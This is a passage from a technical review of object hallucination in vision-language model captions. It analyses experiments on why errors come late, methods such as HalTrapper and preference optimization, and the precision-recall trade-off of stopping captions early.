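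Shen and colleagues then trained models with more weight on certain tokens. If hallucination came simply from learning too little from the image, emphasising image-positive tokens should reduce it. Compared with ordinary training, emphasising these tokens lowered CHAIRs in three of five tests and raised it in two. Emphasising image-negative tokens, which often do not name objects, lowered CHAIRs in all five tests, by 3 to 8 points. The captions stayed about the same length, but recall fell slightly in four of the tests.

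### Neglect or absorption

A small difference between the two runs may mean that the model is neglecting the image, or that the text already contains what the image would add. Suppose the model has written "A man throws a red frisbee to a dog. The dog jumps for the". With the image, it gives "frisbee" a probability of 95 percent, "ball" 4 percent and "backpack" 1 percent. Without the image, it gives them 90, 8 and 2 percent. The KL divergence is 0.02, the same as for the hallucinated backpack, but here the model's most likely word, "frisbee", is correct.

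Favero and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. In one of their examples, the text already mentions a chef, which makes "kitchen" likely even without the image. In another, a model can complete "peanut butter" without the image once it has written most of the phrase.

Even a perfect model could therefore depend less on the image as it writes. Ren and colleagues show that the KL divergence, averaged over images, equals the information the image gives about the output beyond what the text gives. This assumes that the prediction without the image correctly averages over all the images that could go with the text. As a caption describes more of the picture, the image often adds less. Ren and colleagues define hallucination as output that is almost independent of the image, but by that definition the second, correct "frisbee" would also be a hallucination.

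Some evidence also suggests that models neglect the image. M3ID reduced errors by amplifying the image's remaining effect, although recall fell in one model. This amplification should not have reduced errors if the text already contained everything useful from the image.

The language prior can favor real objects as well as false ones, so too strong a correction can also make the model omit objects that are in the image. With λ at 0.1, five times the best value, recall on ordinary captions fell from 53.5 to 45.5 percent. In one example, the model left out the man next to a dog on a leash. Favero and colleagues explain that the earlier text already made "man" likely, so the correction gave the word little support.

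A better test of neglect would compare first mentions of correct and hallucinated objects at the same position, as Zohrabi and colleagues did for attention. Using only first mentions would exclude cases like the second "frisbee", where the text already names the object. Researchers would also need to compare objects of similar size and clarity, and account for how strongly the earlier text suggests each one. If the image still had less effect on later objects, that would be much stronger evidence of neglect than an average over all words.

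## Experiments that move hallucinations earlier or later

In ordinary captions, the amount of text, the kind of object and the number of earlier mistakes all change together as the model writes. Some researchers have tried to separate them by changing one condition, such as the picture, the prompt or a single sentence, and checking whether the hallucinated objects move. Their results bear on four explanations:

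- Dilution: each added word takes some attention away from the image.
- Language priors: the text so far suggests objects that usually go with it.
- Exhausted content: the model runs out of objects that it recognises clearly, so it moves on to harder ones or guesses.
- Accumulated error: one hallucinated object makes further ones more likely.

### Cropped pictures and fuller prompts

In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) cropped each picture to a central square with about a third of the original area and relabelled the objects still visible. In a separate test, they kept the whole picture but put two true sentences about it in the prompt, then asked the model to describe other details. Both changes made hallucinated objects appear earlier in the caption, with position measured as a fraction of caption length.

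Most of their analyses use 500 COCO pictures and three models: LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4. These two tests used only 50, because the researchers had to relabel the cropped pictures by hand. In one example, a street scene, the first hallucination came at word 58 of the ordinary caption, but at about word 32 when they cropped the picture or added to the prompt.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the shift to pressure on the caption to be both coherent and complete. To be coherent, it must fit the earlier text without repeating it, and to be complete, it must keep adding details. Once the model has named everything it recognises, it can do both only by naming things it does not recognise. The model reaches this point sooner when true sentences in the prompt have already mentioned some of the recognisable objects, or when cropping has removed some of them.

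The shift could also come from arithmetic. Suppose a 100-word caption has a hallucinated object at word 70, for a position score of 0.70. If the first 30 words move into the prompt and the rest stays the same, the object is now at word 40 of 70 and scores 0.57, even though the model has made the same mistake. An earlier position therefore does not mean that the model hallucinates more, and Zheng and colleagues report only where the errors fall in these tests, not how many there are.

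### Whether dilution could explain the shift

Adding two sentences to the prompt also puts more text before every word of the answer. This lowers the image's share of attention from the start, so the dilution explanation also predicts earlier errors.

A follow-up test largely deals with this problem. The supplement to *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* gives three prompts with zero, one or two true sentences about the picture. Filler such as "Anything you can say about it would be useful" brings each prompt to four sentences. On average, hallucinated objects still appeared earlier with each true sentence added.

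The prompts have the same number of sentences, though their word counts don't match exactly. An example with a boat on a lake shows this. The word counts include the inserted sentences.

| True sentences in the prompt | Length of the prompt | First hallucinated object in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 words | Word 37 |
| One | 60 words | Word 34 |
| Two | 64 words | Word 14 |

The first true sentence makes the prompt 16 words longer but moves the error by only three words, while the other adds four words and moves the error by 20. If dilution caused the shift, most of it should come with the first sentence. The researchers chose this single example as an illustration, so it cannot settle whether dilution is the cause.

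The extra dilution is probably small anyway. In the earlier toy example, where a text token has ten times the weight of an image token, going from 100 to 125 text tokens lowers the image's share of attention from 37 to 32 percent.

Cropping is a better test of dilution because it doesn't change the prompt. LLaVA-1.5 uses the same number of image tokens for every picture, so cropping doesn't change the ratio of text tokens to image tokens at any given word. If dilution were the only cause, cropping would not make hallucinations appear earlier or later.

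But cropping also cuts through objects at the edges, which makes them harder to recognise, and removes surroundings that could help identify the rest. The new labels leave out whatever lies outside the crop. If the model sees half a dining table and infers a chair, the chair now counts as hallucinated even if the full picture contains one. Cropping may also affect when the model ends its caption, which changes the position score. The result therefore counts against dilution as the only cause, but it does not show that exhausted content is responsible.

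### Similar attention maps and recurring objects

To test their idea about coherence, Zheng and colleagues compared where the model attends when it names different objects in the same caption. They mapped the attention on every image patch for each object, then calculated the cosine similarity between the maps for each pair of objects. This similarity is 1 when the maps have the same proportions and 0 when they do not overlap. Pairs of hallucinated objects had more similar maps than pairs of real ones.

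They interpret this as a conflict between staying with the regions the model has already described and finding new ones. This conflict scatters the model's attention in much the same way for each object the model fails to find.

Scattered attention raises cosine similarity even without a shared target, however. Suppose that an image has four patches:

| Kind of attention | Map for one object | Map for another object | Cosine similarity |
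|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 10%, 70%, 10%, 10% | 0.31 |
| Scattered | 30%, 20%, 30%, 20% | 20%, 30%, 20%, 30% | 0.92 |

In both rows the two objects favour different patches, but the scattered maps look almost the same. The high similarity may therefore mean only that attention is more spread out for hallucinated objects, as Li and colleagues also found. Position could also contribute, because hallucinated objects tend to come late and close together, and Jung and colleagues saw attention drift towards the same irrelevant patches late in captions. Comparing real and hallucinated pairs at matched positions would help separate these effects.

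The test of completeness used five differently worded prompts, each asking for a detailed description of the picture. Zheng and colleagues report that, on average, about 30 percent of the hallucinations were objects that appeared under only one of the five prompts. They conclude that the hallucinations depend on the image rather than varying at random.

The 30 percent figure makes recurrence look more common than it is, because the formula counts an object once for every prompt under which it appears. For example, suppose 30 of 100 appearances are of objects that appear under only one prompt, and the other 70 are of objects that appear under 3.5 prompts on average. Then there are 30 objects of the first kind and 20 of the second, so 60 percent of the distinct objects appear under only one prompt.

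The captions may also have been very similar. In one example, all five say that "a wine glass is also present on the table", most in nearly identical sentences. Recurrence shows that many hallucinations are stable, but a misread patch or a strong language prior could produce the same object each time without any pressure to be complete.

### HalTrapper

Zheng and colleagues also built a method on their explanation, to check whether it could find and prevent errors. HalTrapper deliberately makes the model hallucinate, then uses the results to write a better caption:

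1. The model writes an ordinary caption. HalTrapper replaces the EOS token with "There is also", which forces the model to name another object. It then flags any object in the caption whose attention map is very similar to that of the forced object.
2. The model imagines what might lie outside the picture in eight directions and says what in the picture suggests it. HalTrapper flags objects that the model imagines more often than it describes them as visible.
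3. The model writes a new caption, while HalTrapper lowers the scores of the flagged objects.

For the last step, the model runs twice at each token, once normally and once with a list of the flagged objects placed after the image. The two runs give each word a new score:

new score = 2 × normal score − score with the list

Suppose "backpack" normally scores 4 and "bench" scores 3. If the list contains "backpack", that word's score in that run might rise to 6 while "bench" stays at 3. The new scores are 2 × 4 − 6 = 2 for "backpack" and 2 × 3 − 3 = 3 for "bench", so "bench" now scores higher.

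With greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5, HalTrapper cut CHAIRs from 52.2 to 41.6 percent and CHAIRi from 14.6 to 11.9 percent. Recall barely changed, from 80.3 to 80.1 percent, and the captions still averaged about 100 words, so the improvement does not come from shorter captions or from naming fewer real objects. The newer Qwen2-VL improved less on AMBER, where its CHAIR fell from 6.6 to 5.6 percent while its Cover fell from 71.8 to 70.9 percent.

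This is a good result for a method that needs no training, but it is weaker as a test of the explanation, because lowering the scores of flagged objects should reduce errors whenever the flags are accurate, whatever caused the errors. Combining the two ways of flagging also gave little or no further reduction, though one might expect more if they caught separate kinds of error. In a test with random sampling, each alone lowered CHAIRi from 18.8 percent to between 14.4 and 14.9 percent, and both together lowered it to 14.5 percent.

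Zheng and colleagues report that comparing attention maps detects hallucinated objects in LLaVA-1.5 captions with an AUROC of 82.3, compared with 70.7 for relative position. Chen and colleagues found an AUROC of 84.7 for relative position with the same model when they scored only first mentions. If Zheng and colleagues scored every mention, late repetitions of real objects would explain the much lower AUROC for position in their test. The attention maps might then have little or no advantage on first mentions.

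The benefit may also be narrower than CHAIR suggests. On 50 COCO pictures, GPT-4o rated the accuracy of the captions, including colours, counts and positions, at 6.06 out of 10 without HalTrapper and 6.12 with it. In one of the researchers' examples, HalTrapper flagged a car in the background of a kite-flying scene. The new caption has no car but mentions a carousel, which CHAIR does not count.

### Asking for the smallest things first

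If late errors come mostly from small and unclear objects, they should appear earlier when the model describes those objects first. Chen and colleagues tested this by prompting the model to describe the "least obvious, smallest, or hardest-to-see" elements first and the most prominent objects afterwards. To keep the objects the same, their main comparison included only objects the model named under both this prompt and the ordinary one.

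Hallucinated objects appeared much earlier in LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions than they had under the ordinary prompt. Token position had predicted errors well under that prompt, but now it did no better than the detectors that use only word probabilities. The two detectors that add up attention fell almost to chance. They also lost much of their advantage on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, but less on Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

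Chen and colleagues hypothesize that errors usually come late because of object difficulty. This explanation fits the result better than dilution does, because the errors now come when the model has written little text and the image's share of attention is still high.

One weakness is that the prompt may itself encourage guessing. A model told to begin with something barely visible may name a plausible object when it cannot find one, as it might when it has run out of things to say. With few clearly recognisable objects to describe, the model could be misidentifying real objects or inventing ones that are not in the image.

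Because the comparison includes only objects that appear under both prompts, it shows that the same hallucinated objects can come early or late, but not whether the new order changes the total number of errors. A further test would check the prominent objects, which now come last. The model should name them as accurately at the end of a caption as at the beginning if difficulty is the whole explanation, and less accurately if length matters too.

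### Removing false objects from one sentence

The experiments described so far change the picture or the request. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed what the model had already written. This experiment motivated SENTINEL, the training method the paper presents.

One experiment started from captions of 300 COCO pictures. The model wrote five candidates for the second sentence, and a separate object detector checked whether the objects in each one were in the picture. The model then continued from a candidate with no hallucinated objects. The later sentences had fewer hallucinated objects and more real ones than those in ordinary greedy captions. Doing this only at the third sentence had a similar effect.

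Peng and colleagues conclude that hallucinations spread from one sentence to the next. Their experiment uses the same pictures in both conditions and directly changes only one sentence. This makes it better evidence than a correlation between early and late errors, which could arise simply because some pictures are difficult.

But the new sentence may differ from the old one in more than its accuracy. Suppose the ordinary second sentence of the frisbee caption names a bench and a hallucinated backpack, while the clean one says only that the dog is jumping. The clean sentence leaves the bench for later, so the model has one more real object to name before it runs out. Running out later would produce the same pattern even if early errors did not cause later ones. A fairer comparison would use two sentences that name the same real objects and differ only in whether they add a false one.

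Peng and colleagues also applied the check to every sentence of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions. On AMBER, CHAIR fell from 8.4 to 5.5 percent, and the share of descriptions with an error fell from 35.5 to 26.8 percent. These drops include the many false objects that the detector removed directly and any others that the cleaner text may have prevented.

### Snowballing in conversation

Stronger evidence that false text misleads a model comes from question answering rather than captioning. In *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) first ran a small test of GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2. They asked each model to describe a picture and, when it hallucinated, asked a question about the mistake. They then looked at the questions that the model could answer correctly without the description. When these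 questions followed the model's own faulty description, more than 59 percent of the answers repeated the hallucination.

For their main test, they used 4,973 questions about pictures and had ChatGPT write a false description for each one. The model being tested saw the picture, then this description presented as its own earlier answer, and then the question. As controls, they replaced the false description with a true one or with an exchange unrelated to the picture's content. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

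| Model | Question alone | After a true description | After an irrelevant exchange | After a false description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.2 | 89.3 | 65.4 | 15.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.9 | 87.8 | 74.6 | 20.0 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 59.9 | 86.1 | 54.9 | 4.5 |
| CogVLM | 75.2 | 93.2 | 74.7 | 2.6 |

For LLaVA-1.5, irrelevant text lowers accuracy by about 6 points and false text lowers it by 56. The content of the text therefore matters far more than its presence, which is hard to explain by dilution. The true descriptions raise accuracy above the level for the question alone, so these models rely on the text whether it is right or wrong.

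Hallucinations about objects that were not in the picture were especially likely to snowball, and nearly all the answers switched to match the false description. GPT-4V was much less affected. Its accuracy fell from 60.5 to 52.0 percent, and it sometimes corrected the mistake.

The test probably overstates how much errors spread within a caption. Each question is about exactly what the description got wrong, so a model only has to repeat the error. For errors to accumulate in a caption, an invented backpack must lead the model to invent something else, such as a hiker, which is a weaker effect than repetition. The models tested also all date from 2024 or earlier, and the result for GPT-4V suggests that snowballing may be much weaker in today's strongest models.

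### A parallel test without pictures

Text-only models have a similar problem with length, and the explanations are easier to test in them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, 2025) had GPT-4o write biographies and checked each fact against Wikipedia and, if necessary, Google Search. The share of correct facts fell from 94.5 percent in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5 percent in those of about 500. They then tested three possible causes separately.

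One test of accumulated error changed facts in the first sentence of a biography, for example by giving a wrong date of birth, and had the model continue. After the altered sentence, 91.2 percent of the facts in the rest of the biography were correct, compared with 90.8 percent after the original. A wrong fact made the next one slightly more likely to be wrong, but the effect disappeared after that.

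In a test of the effect of earlier text, the model wrote a 200-word section on a person's career after a section on another topic. Lengthening the earlier section from about 100 words to 400 or more changed the accuracy of the career section by no more than about 0.3 percentage points.

To test whether exhausted content lowers accuracy, Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics. They combined answers so that each topic contributed the same number of words to both conditions. Accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher with two topics. They conclude that running out of reliable facts is the main reason longer answers are less accurate.

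The design is more careful than that of most caption experiments, but the result may not carry over to captions. GPT-4o recalled these facts from training, while a VLM gets them from a picture that remains in its input throughout. A wrong date of birth also implies little about the rest of a person's life, whereas mentioning a dining table that isn't there makes a model more likely to add chairs and plates. A similar test for captions could compare 200 words about one picture with 100 words about each of two, with both pictures in the input each time.

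### What the four accounts predict

The table compares the predictions with the results of the experiments on pictures. "Earlier" and "late" refer to where hallucinated objects appear in the caption.

| Experiment | Dilution | Language priors | Exhausted content | Accumulated error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two true sentences added to the prompt | Earlier | Earlier | Earlier | No shift | Earlier |
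| True sentences replace filler in the prompt | Little shift | Earlier | Earlier | No shift | Earlier |
| Cropped picture | No shift | Unclear | Earlier | No shift | Earlier |
| Smallest things first | Late | Late | Earlier | Late | Earlier, but less so in some models |
| Clean second sentence | No change | Fewer later errors | Depends on the objects left to name | Fewer later errors | Fewer later errors |
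| False description before a question | Small drop in accuracy | Large drop | No drop | Large drop | Large drop in open models, small in GPT-4V |

The exhausted-content account is the only one that predicts all four shifts in position, if it includes the move from easy objects to hard ones. But it cannot explain why a false description misleads a model about something it could otherwise see. Dilution correctly predicts only the shift in the first row, which every other account except accumulated error also predicts.

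Language priors and accumulated error are difficult to tell apart because both work through the text the model has already written. A language prior can cause a hallucination even when all of that text is true, as when a model correctly mentions a kitchen and then adds a microwave that is not there, whereas accumulated error requires an earlier mistake.

The accounts can also work together. In the frisbee caption, exhausted content could explain why the model starts to guess, and a language prior could explain why it guesses a backpack rather than a fork. If the next sentence describes a hiker looking for the backpack, that would be accumulated error.

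## What stopping earlier gains and what it loses

A caption that ends sooner contains fewer late errors, whatever their cause, but it also omits real objects that the model would have named late. Stopping earlier therefore raises precision and lowers recall. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the objects named late are in the image and on who will use the description.

The same trade-off makes other remedies hard to judge. Many methods that reduce hallucination also make a model name fewer objects, so stopping the original model sooner might achieve part of their benefit.

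### When one more object is worth naming

F1 combines precision and recall, and it gives a simple rule for when to add an object. Suppose a caption names m distinct objects, of which c are correct, and the image contains g objects. Precision is c/m and recall is c/g, so:

F1 = 2c / (m + g)

Naming one more object adds 1 to m, and also adds 1 to c if the object is really there. If the chance of that is p, the expected F1 becomes 2(c + p) / (m + g + 1). This is higher than before when:

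p > c / (m + g) = F1 / 2

Naming one more object raises F1, on average, if its chance of being correct is more than half the current F1. The frisbee caption from the first section names five distinct objects, four of them correct, and the image contains six. Its F1 is 72.7 percent, so the break-even chance is 36.4 percent. Adding the car, which is in the picture, would raise F1 to 83.3 percent, while adding a fork, which is not, would lower it to 66.7 percent.

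Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, derived the general result for classifiers. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the best cut-off for F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. Since F1 can't exceed 100 percent, this cut-off is never above 50 percent, so naming an object that is probably absent can raise the expected F1. They also show that a classifier with no information gets its best F1 by answering "yes" to everything.

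A threshold of 50 percent is too lenient for some users. A sighted person can compare the description with the picture and ignore a false object, but someone who relies on the description because they cannot see the picture has no way to check it. If a false object does k times as much harm as a correct one does good, naming an object is worthwhile only when p, the probability that it is in the picture, exceeds k / (k + 1). This threshold is 50 percent when k is 1 and 80 percent when k is 4.

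A weighted version of F1 can also express a stricter preference. In the notation used here, the definition in *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) becomes:

F_b = (1 + b²) × c / (b² × g + m)

F_b equals F1 when b = 1, and a smaller b gives precision more weight. The same derivation gives a break-even chance of F_b / (1 + b²). For the frisbee caption with b = 0.5, F0.5 is 76.9 percent and the break-even chance is 61.5 percent, well above the 36.4 percent for F1.

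### Every stopping point from one run

Lee measures the trade-off by adding a constant, called an EOS bias, to the score of the end-of-sequence token at every step. A positive bias makes the model stop earlier, and a negative one later. Varying the bias traces the model's stopping curve, its hallucination rate at each level of recall.

With greedy decoding, a single set of captions is enough to test every bias. The bias changes only the score of the EOS token, so until the biased caption ends, the model picks the same words as it would without the bias, and those words lead to the same scores at the next step, before the bias is added. One can therefore take the ordinary caption, record how far the best other token leads EOS at each step, and cut the caption at the first step where the lead is no larger than the bias.

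Suppose this lead is 6 after the first sentence of a caption, 3 after the second and 1 after the third, and much larger in the middle of sentences. A bias of 2 then ends the caption after the third sentence, and a bias of 4 ends it after the second. For negative biases, Lee generates one long caption with a bias of −10 and cuts it in the same way for every bias above that. As a check, Lee also generated captions for 16 pictures directly at five positive biases, and all of them matched the cut versions. Cutting does not work with random sampling, where each bias needs its own run.

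The table shows four points on the curve for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 COCO pictures. The object counts and F-scores are calculated from Lee's published rates, with each category counted once per caption.

| Recall | Correct objects | Hallucinated objects | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.1% (no bias) | 1,246 | 458 | 76.5% | 74.4% |
| 79.2% | 1,232 | 405 | 77.2% | 76.0% |
| 72.3% | 1,124 | 239 | 77.1% | 80.2% |
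| 70.4% | 1,095 | 215 | 76.5% | 80.6% |

Stopping early enough to lower recall from 80.1 to 70.4 percent removes 243 false objects and 151 real ones. F1 ends up where it started because the share of removed objects that are correct, about 38 percent, is almost exactly half of F1. Someone who cares more about precision would prefer the shorter captions, since F0.5 rises by six points. The first objects removed as the bias increases seem to be the least reliable. Between the top two rows, only about one in five of the removed objects is correct, although the counts are small enough that chance could matter.

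The result is similar in other models of the same generation. Wu, Zhang and Song (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Neglect*, cut captions by LLaVA-1.5, Shikra, Qwen-VL and InstructBLIP to their first 64 tokens. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell by 14 to 20 percentage points, but F1 changed by only −1.6 to +0.4 points.

### Four trained models that name fewer objects

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the one marked as better. To reduce hallucination, researchers mark the more accurate of two descriptions. Lee tested four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained in this way, which differ mainly in the source of the preferences:

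- RLAIF-V learned from the feedback of open AI models.
- CHAIR-DPO learned from CHAIR scores.
- CSR learned from the model's own ratings, adjusted by a separate model that matches images with text.
- HA-DPO learned to avoid answers into which its developers had inserted hallucinations.

The table gives the results on a first set of 500 COCO pictures. (The stopping curve above comes from a second set with no pictures in common.)

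| Model | CHAIRi | Recall | F1 | Words | Distinct categories per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA-1.5 | 14.39% | 80.5% | 76.9% | 89.7 | 3.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.39% | 68.4% | 78.7% | 93.4 | 2.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.90% | 65.1% | 76.5% | 77.6 | 2.1 |
| CSR | 5.49% | 66.0% | 75.7% | 75.1 | 2.2 |
| HA-DPO | 12.07% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 83.5 | 2.8 |

All four have lower recall, and none has a statistically significant gain in F1 (counted by distinct object), although three look like major improvements when judged by CHAIRi alone. On the second set, CSR's F1 was 2.0 points lower than the original model's, a statistically significant difference.

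Lee then asked how much of the gain the original model could reproduce by stopping early. For each trained model, a positive EOS bias lowers the original model's recall to the same level. The stopping share is:

stopping share = (original CHAIRi − CHAIRi after early stopping) / (original CHAIRi − trained model's CHAIRi)

For RLAIF-V, the original model has a CHAIRi of about 7.65 percent when its recall falls to 68.4 percent. The share is therefore (14.39 − 7.65) / (14.39 − 3.39), or 61 percent. Lee chose the bias on one half of the pictures and compared the models on the other half, to avoid fitting the bias to chance features of the pictures.

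| Model | Share at equal recall, first COCO set | Second COCO set | AMBER | Share at equal word count, first COCO set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 61% | 58% | 20% | 0% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 77% | 61% | 64% | 14% |
| CSR | 86% | 74% | 103% | 22% |

HA-DPO's gain is too small to reliably estimate what share of it comes from stopping earlier. RLAIF-V's coverage on AMBER fell by only 1.8 points, so very little early stopping is needed to match that drop, and most of RLAIF-V's gain remains after accounting for it.

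The last column shows why comparing captions of equal length can mislead. RLAIF-V writes slightly more words than the original model but names a third fewer categories. The original model reaches the same recall in only 52 words, compared with RLAIF-V's 93. In an equal-length comparison, early stopping seems to explain none of RLAIF-V's gain, because the original model's captions are already shorter and don't need to be cut.

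*Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (2026) reports that its method, INFUSE, keeps answers about as long as the original model's, and takes this as a sign that the lower hallucination rate does not come from truncated answers. Similar length is fair evidence against truncation, but a model can also write just as much about fewer objects.

### How much of the gain remains

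At equal recall, RLAIF-V's CHAIRi is still 4.3 to 5.0 points lower than the original model's on the two COCO sets. The difference is 2.4 to 4.6 points for CHAIR-DPO and 1.3 to 2.5 points for CSR.

Even this may overstate CSR's advantage. CHAIRi counts repeated mentions, so repetition can dilute it. At equal recall, CSR's captions contain an average of 6.2 object mentions, compared with 4.3 for the original model stopped early. CSR has no advantage on CHAIRs, which repetition does not dilute. A hallucinated object appears in 21.0 percent of its captions and 20.0 percent of the stopped original's. RLAIF-V keeps an advantage on this measure (14.8 percent against 22.4), as does CHAIR-DPO (14.0 against 18.6).

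RLAIF-V also seems to have learned something that depends on the image. Lee gave each trained model the original model's captions and measured how much training had changed the log-probability of each object word. RLAIF-V lowered it by an average of 6.9 for hallucinated objects and 2.7 for real ones. This difference of about 4.2 shrank to less than 1 when Lee used the wrong picture. In the other three models, the difference was below 0.6 and was no larger with the right picture than with the wrong one.

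The same pattern appears in the POPE benchmark's yes/no questions, where answering "no" more often is the equivalent of stopping early. RLAIF-V was 3.4 to 5.6 points less accurate than the original model. Lee adjusted the original model's odds of answering "yes" so that it gave that answer as often as each trained model did. The adjusted model's accuracy was then within 0.8 points of the trained model's in every test.

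### Making the trained models write more

If the trained models learned only to stop sooner, making them continue should bring back the missing objects. Lee tested this with negative EOS biases down to −10 and used only results where fewer than 5 percent of captions reached the 512-token limit.

| Model | Average words | Added object mentions | Mentions of a new category | Lost recall recovered |
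|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 93 → 98 | 93 | 6 | 2% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 78 → 117 | 989 | 38 | 9% |
| CSR | 75 → 90 | 529 | 19 | 4% |

On AMBER, the models recovered somewhat more of their lost coverage, 8 to 24 percent. HA-DPO recovered 58 percent of its lost recall on COCO, but it had lost only 4.5 points.

This is a weak test for RLAIF-V, because even the largest bias added only five words per caption. In one case, it added a closing sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake to a caption that already mentioned the people and the cake. CHAIR-DPO provides better evidence because its captions became 50 percent longer. Even so, 96 percent of the added mentions repeated a category already in the caption.

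Training therefore changed what these models mention as well as when they stop. Stopping early can reproduce much of the improvement in CHAIRi even if the trained models did not achieve it that way, and Lee does not claim that they did. The CHAIR-DPO result also bears on the link between length and hallucination, because a model that repeats itself can write much more text without naming many new objects, real or false.

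### Putting the missing objects back

The original model's captions still name about half of the real categories that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR leave out. Lee uses this in a method called base-guided restoration:

1. Both the original and the trained model describe the picture.
2. The method lists the categories that only the original model named.
3. For each one, it looks up the log-probability that the original model gave to the first token of the word when it first wrote it.
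4. If this is above a threshold, it adds a sentence such as "There is also a handbag in the image." to the trained model's caption.

The method does not check the additions against the picture. Lee used the first COCO set to choose a threshold for each trained model so that its recall would match the original model's, then applied the same thresholds to the second set.

| Model | Recall | Distinct objects that are hallucinated | Added categories that are correct | Half the F1 before | F1 |
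|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 66.4% → 79.2% | 8.4% → 21.6% | 44.8% | 38.5% | 77.0% → 78.8% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 64.6% → 79.5% | 7.6% → 25.0% | 41.4% | 38.0% | 76.0% → 77.2% |
| CSR | 64.7% → 79.7% | 12.2% → 25.8% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 74.5% → 76.9% |

These figures illustrate the F1 rule, which holds for a batch of additions as well as for a single one. In all three models, more than half of the added categories are wrong, but F1 still rises because the share that is correct is above half the previous F1. The rise for CHAIR-DPO is not statistically significant.

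By this rule, the threshold is also too loose if F1 is the goal. Lee reports a stricter threshold for CHAIR-DPO that adds 408 categories instead of 565 and gives an F1 of 78.3 percent. Only about 27 percent of the other 157 additions must then have been correct, which is below the break-even chance of 39 percent. They bring recall up to the original model's level but lower F1.

For a user who cannot check the picture, restoration would probably make CHAIR-DPO's captions worse. The share of captions with at least one hallucinated object rises from 15.2 to 52.4 percent, and F0.5 falls from about 85 to 76 percent. For one picture of a parking lot, restoration added a truck that was in the picture to RLAIF-V's caption, but it also added a car and a fire hydrant that were not.

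Restoration uses two models, so it should be compared with running only the original model and stopping it slightly early. At the same recall, 21.6 percent of the distinct objects in RLAIF-V's restored captions are hallucinated, compared with 24.7 percent for the original model stopped early. The difference is not significant for CHAIR-DPO or CSR. At a recall about halfway between those of the trained and original models, restoration is clearly better for both RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO.

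Lee's results come from one model family, one prompt and greedy decoding, and they cover only objects. LLaVA-1.5 is an old model, so the share of the gain from training that stopping earlier reproduces could be quite different for current models. An EOS bias is also only one way to shorten descriptions. When Lee asked the original model to describe each picture "briefly", its CHAIRi was 11.5 percent at a recall of 79.0 percent, compared with 13.2 percent for early stopping at the same recall. That difference was not significant on COCO, but a similar difference on AMBER was. Better ways of being brief might reproduce even more of the gain from training.

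### The same trade-off in other methods

The pattern also appears with methods that change how a model generates text without retraining it. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six such methods on three models with 7 billion parameters. On LLaVA-NeXT, CHAIRs and recall tended to fall together, with a correlation of 0.73. With only seven data points (the original model and the six methods), the correlation falls just short of statistical significance, but the results for the other two models are mostly similar.

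The individual results are more informative than the correlation. CEI and AFTER adjust the model's internal vectors, while CAAC adjusts its attention.

| Model and method | CHAIRs | Recall | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46.6% | 79.6% | 88 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with CEI | 31.0% | 68.6% | 75 |
| InstructBLIP | 50.8% | 75.7% | 102 |
| InstructBLIP with CEI | 30.4% | 69.2% | 103 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 33.0% | 64.7% | 173 |
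| LLaVA-NeXT with AFTER | 25.8% | 62.9% | 216 |
| LLaVA-NeXT with CAAC | 30.0% | 64.8% | 152 |

Caption length is a poor guide to coverage. Recall fell in some captions that became shorter, but also in some that stayed the same length or became longer. With CAAC, LLaVA-NeXT's captions became shorter without losing recall.

Fazli and colleagues use the term "risk suppression" for this pattern, in which the model makes fewer errors because it makes fewer claims. They use it to describe the scores, not to explain how each method works. Some results don't fit the pattern. AFTER, for example, reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with an error on AMBER from 31.3 to 30.3 percent while raising coverage from 48.7 to 51.4 percent.

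*Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence of a hidden EOS bias in VTI, the method from the first section that shortened captions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues fed LLaVA-1.5 fixed captions and measured the lead of the best other token over EOS, the same quantity that determines Lee's cuts. VTI reduced this lead throughout the caption. In their tests, VTI lowered CHAIRs from 48.8 to 40.7 percent, while average length fell from 98.7 to 80.3 and recall from 77.7 to 75.1 percent.

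Preference optimization can reduce hallucination without reducing coverage, at least for the objects that AMBER lists. When Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, trained LLaVA-1.6 with ordinary direct preference optimization, its AMBER CHAIR fell from 8.3 to 5.9 percent, while coverage stayed at 61.0 percent. Their own method, which adds preferences between images and between parts of an answer, reduced CHAIR further to 3.7 percent, but coverage fell to 57.8 percent. On another model, Muffin, both kinds of training lowered coverage.

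### Comparisons at a fixed token limit

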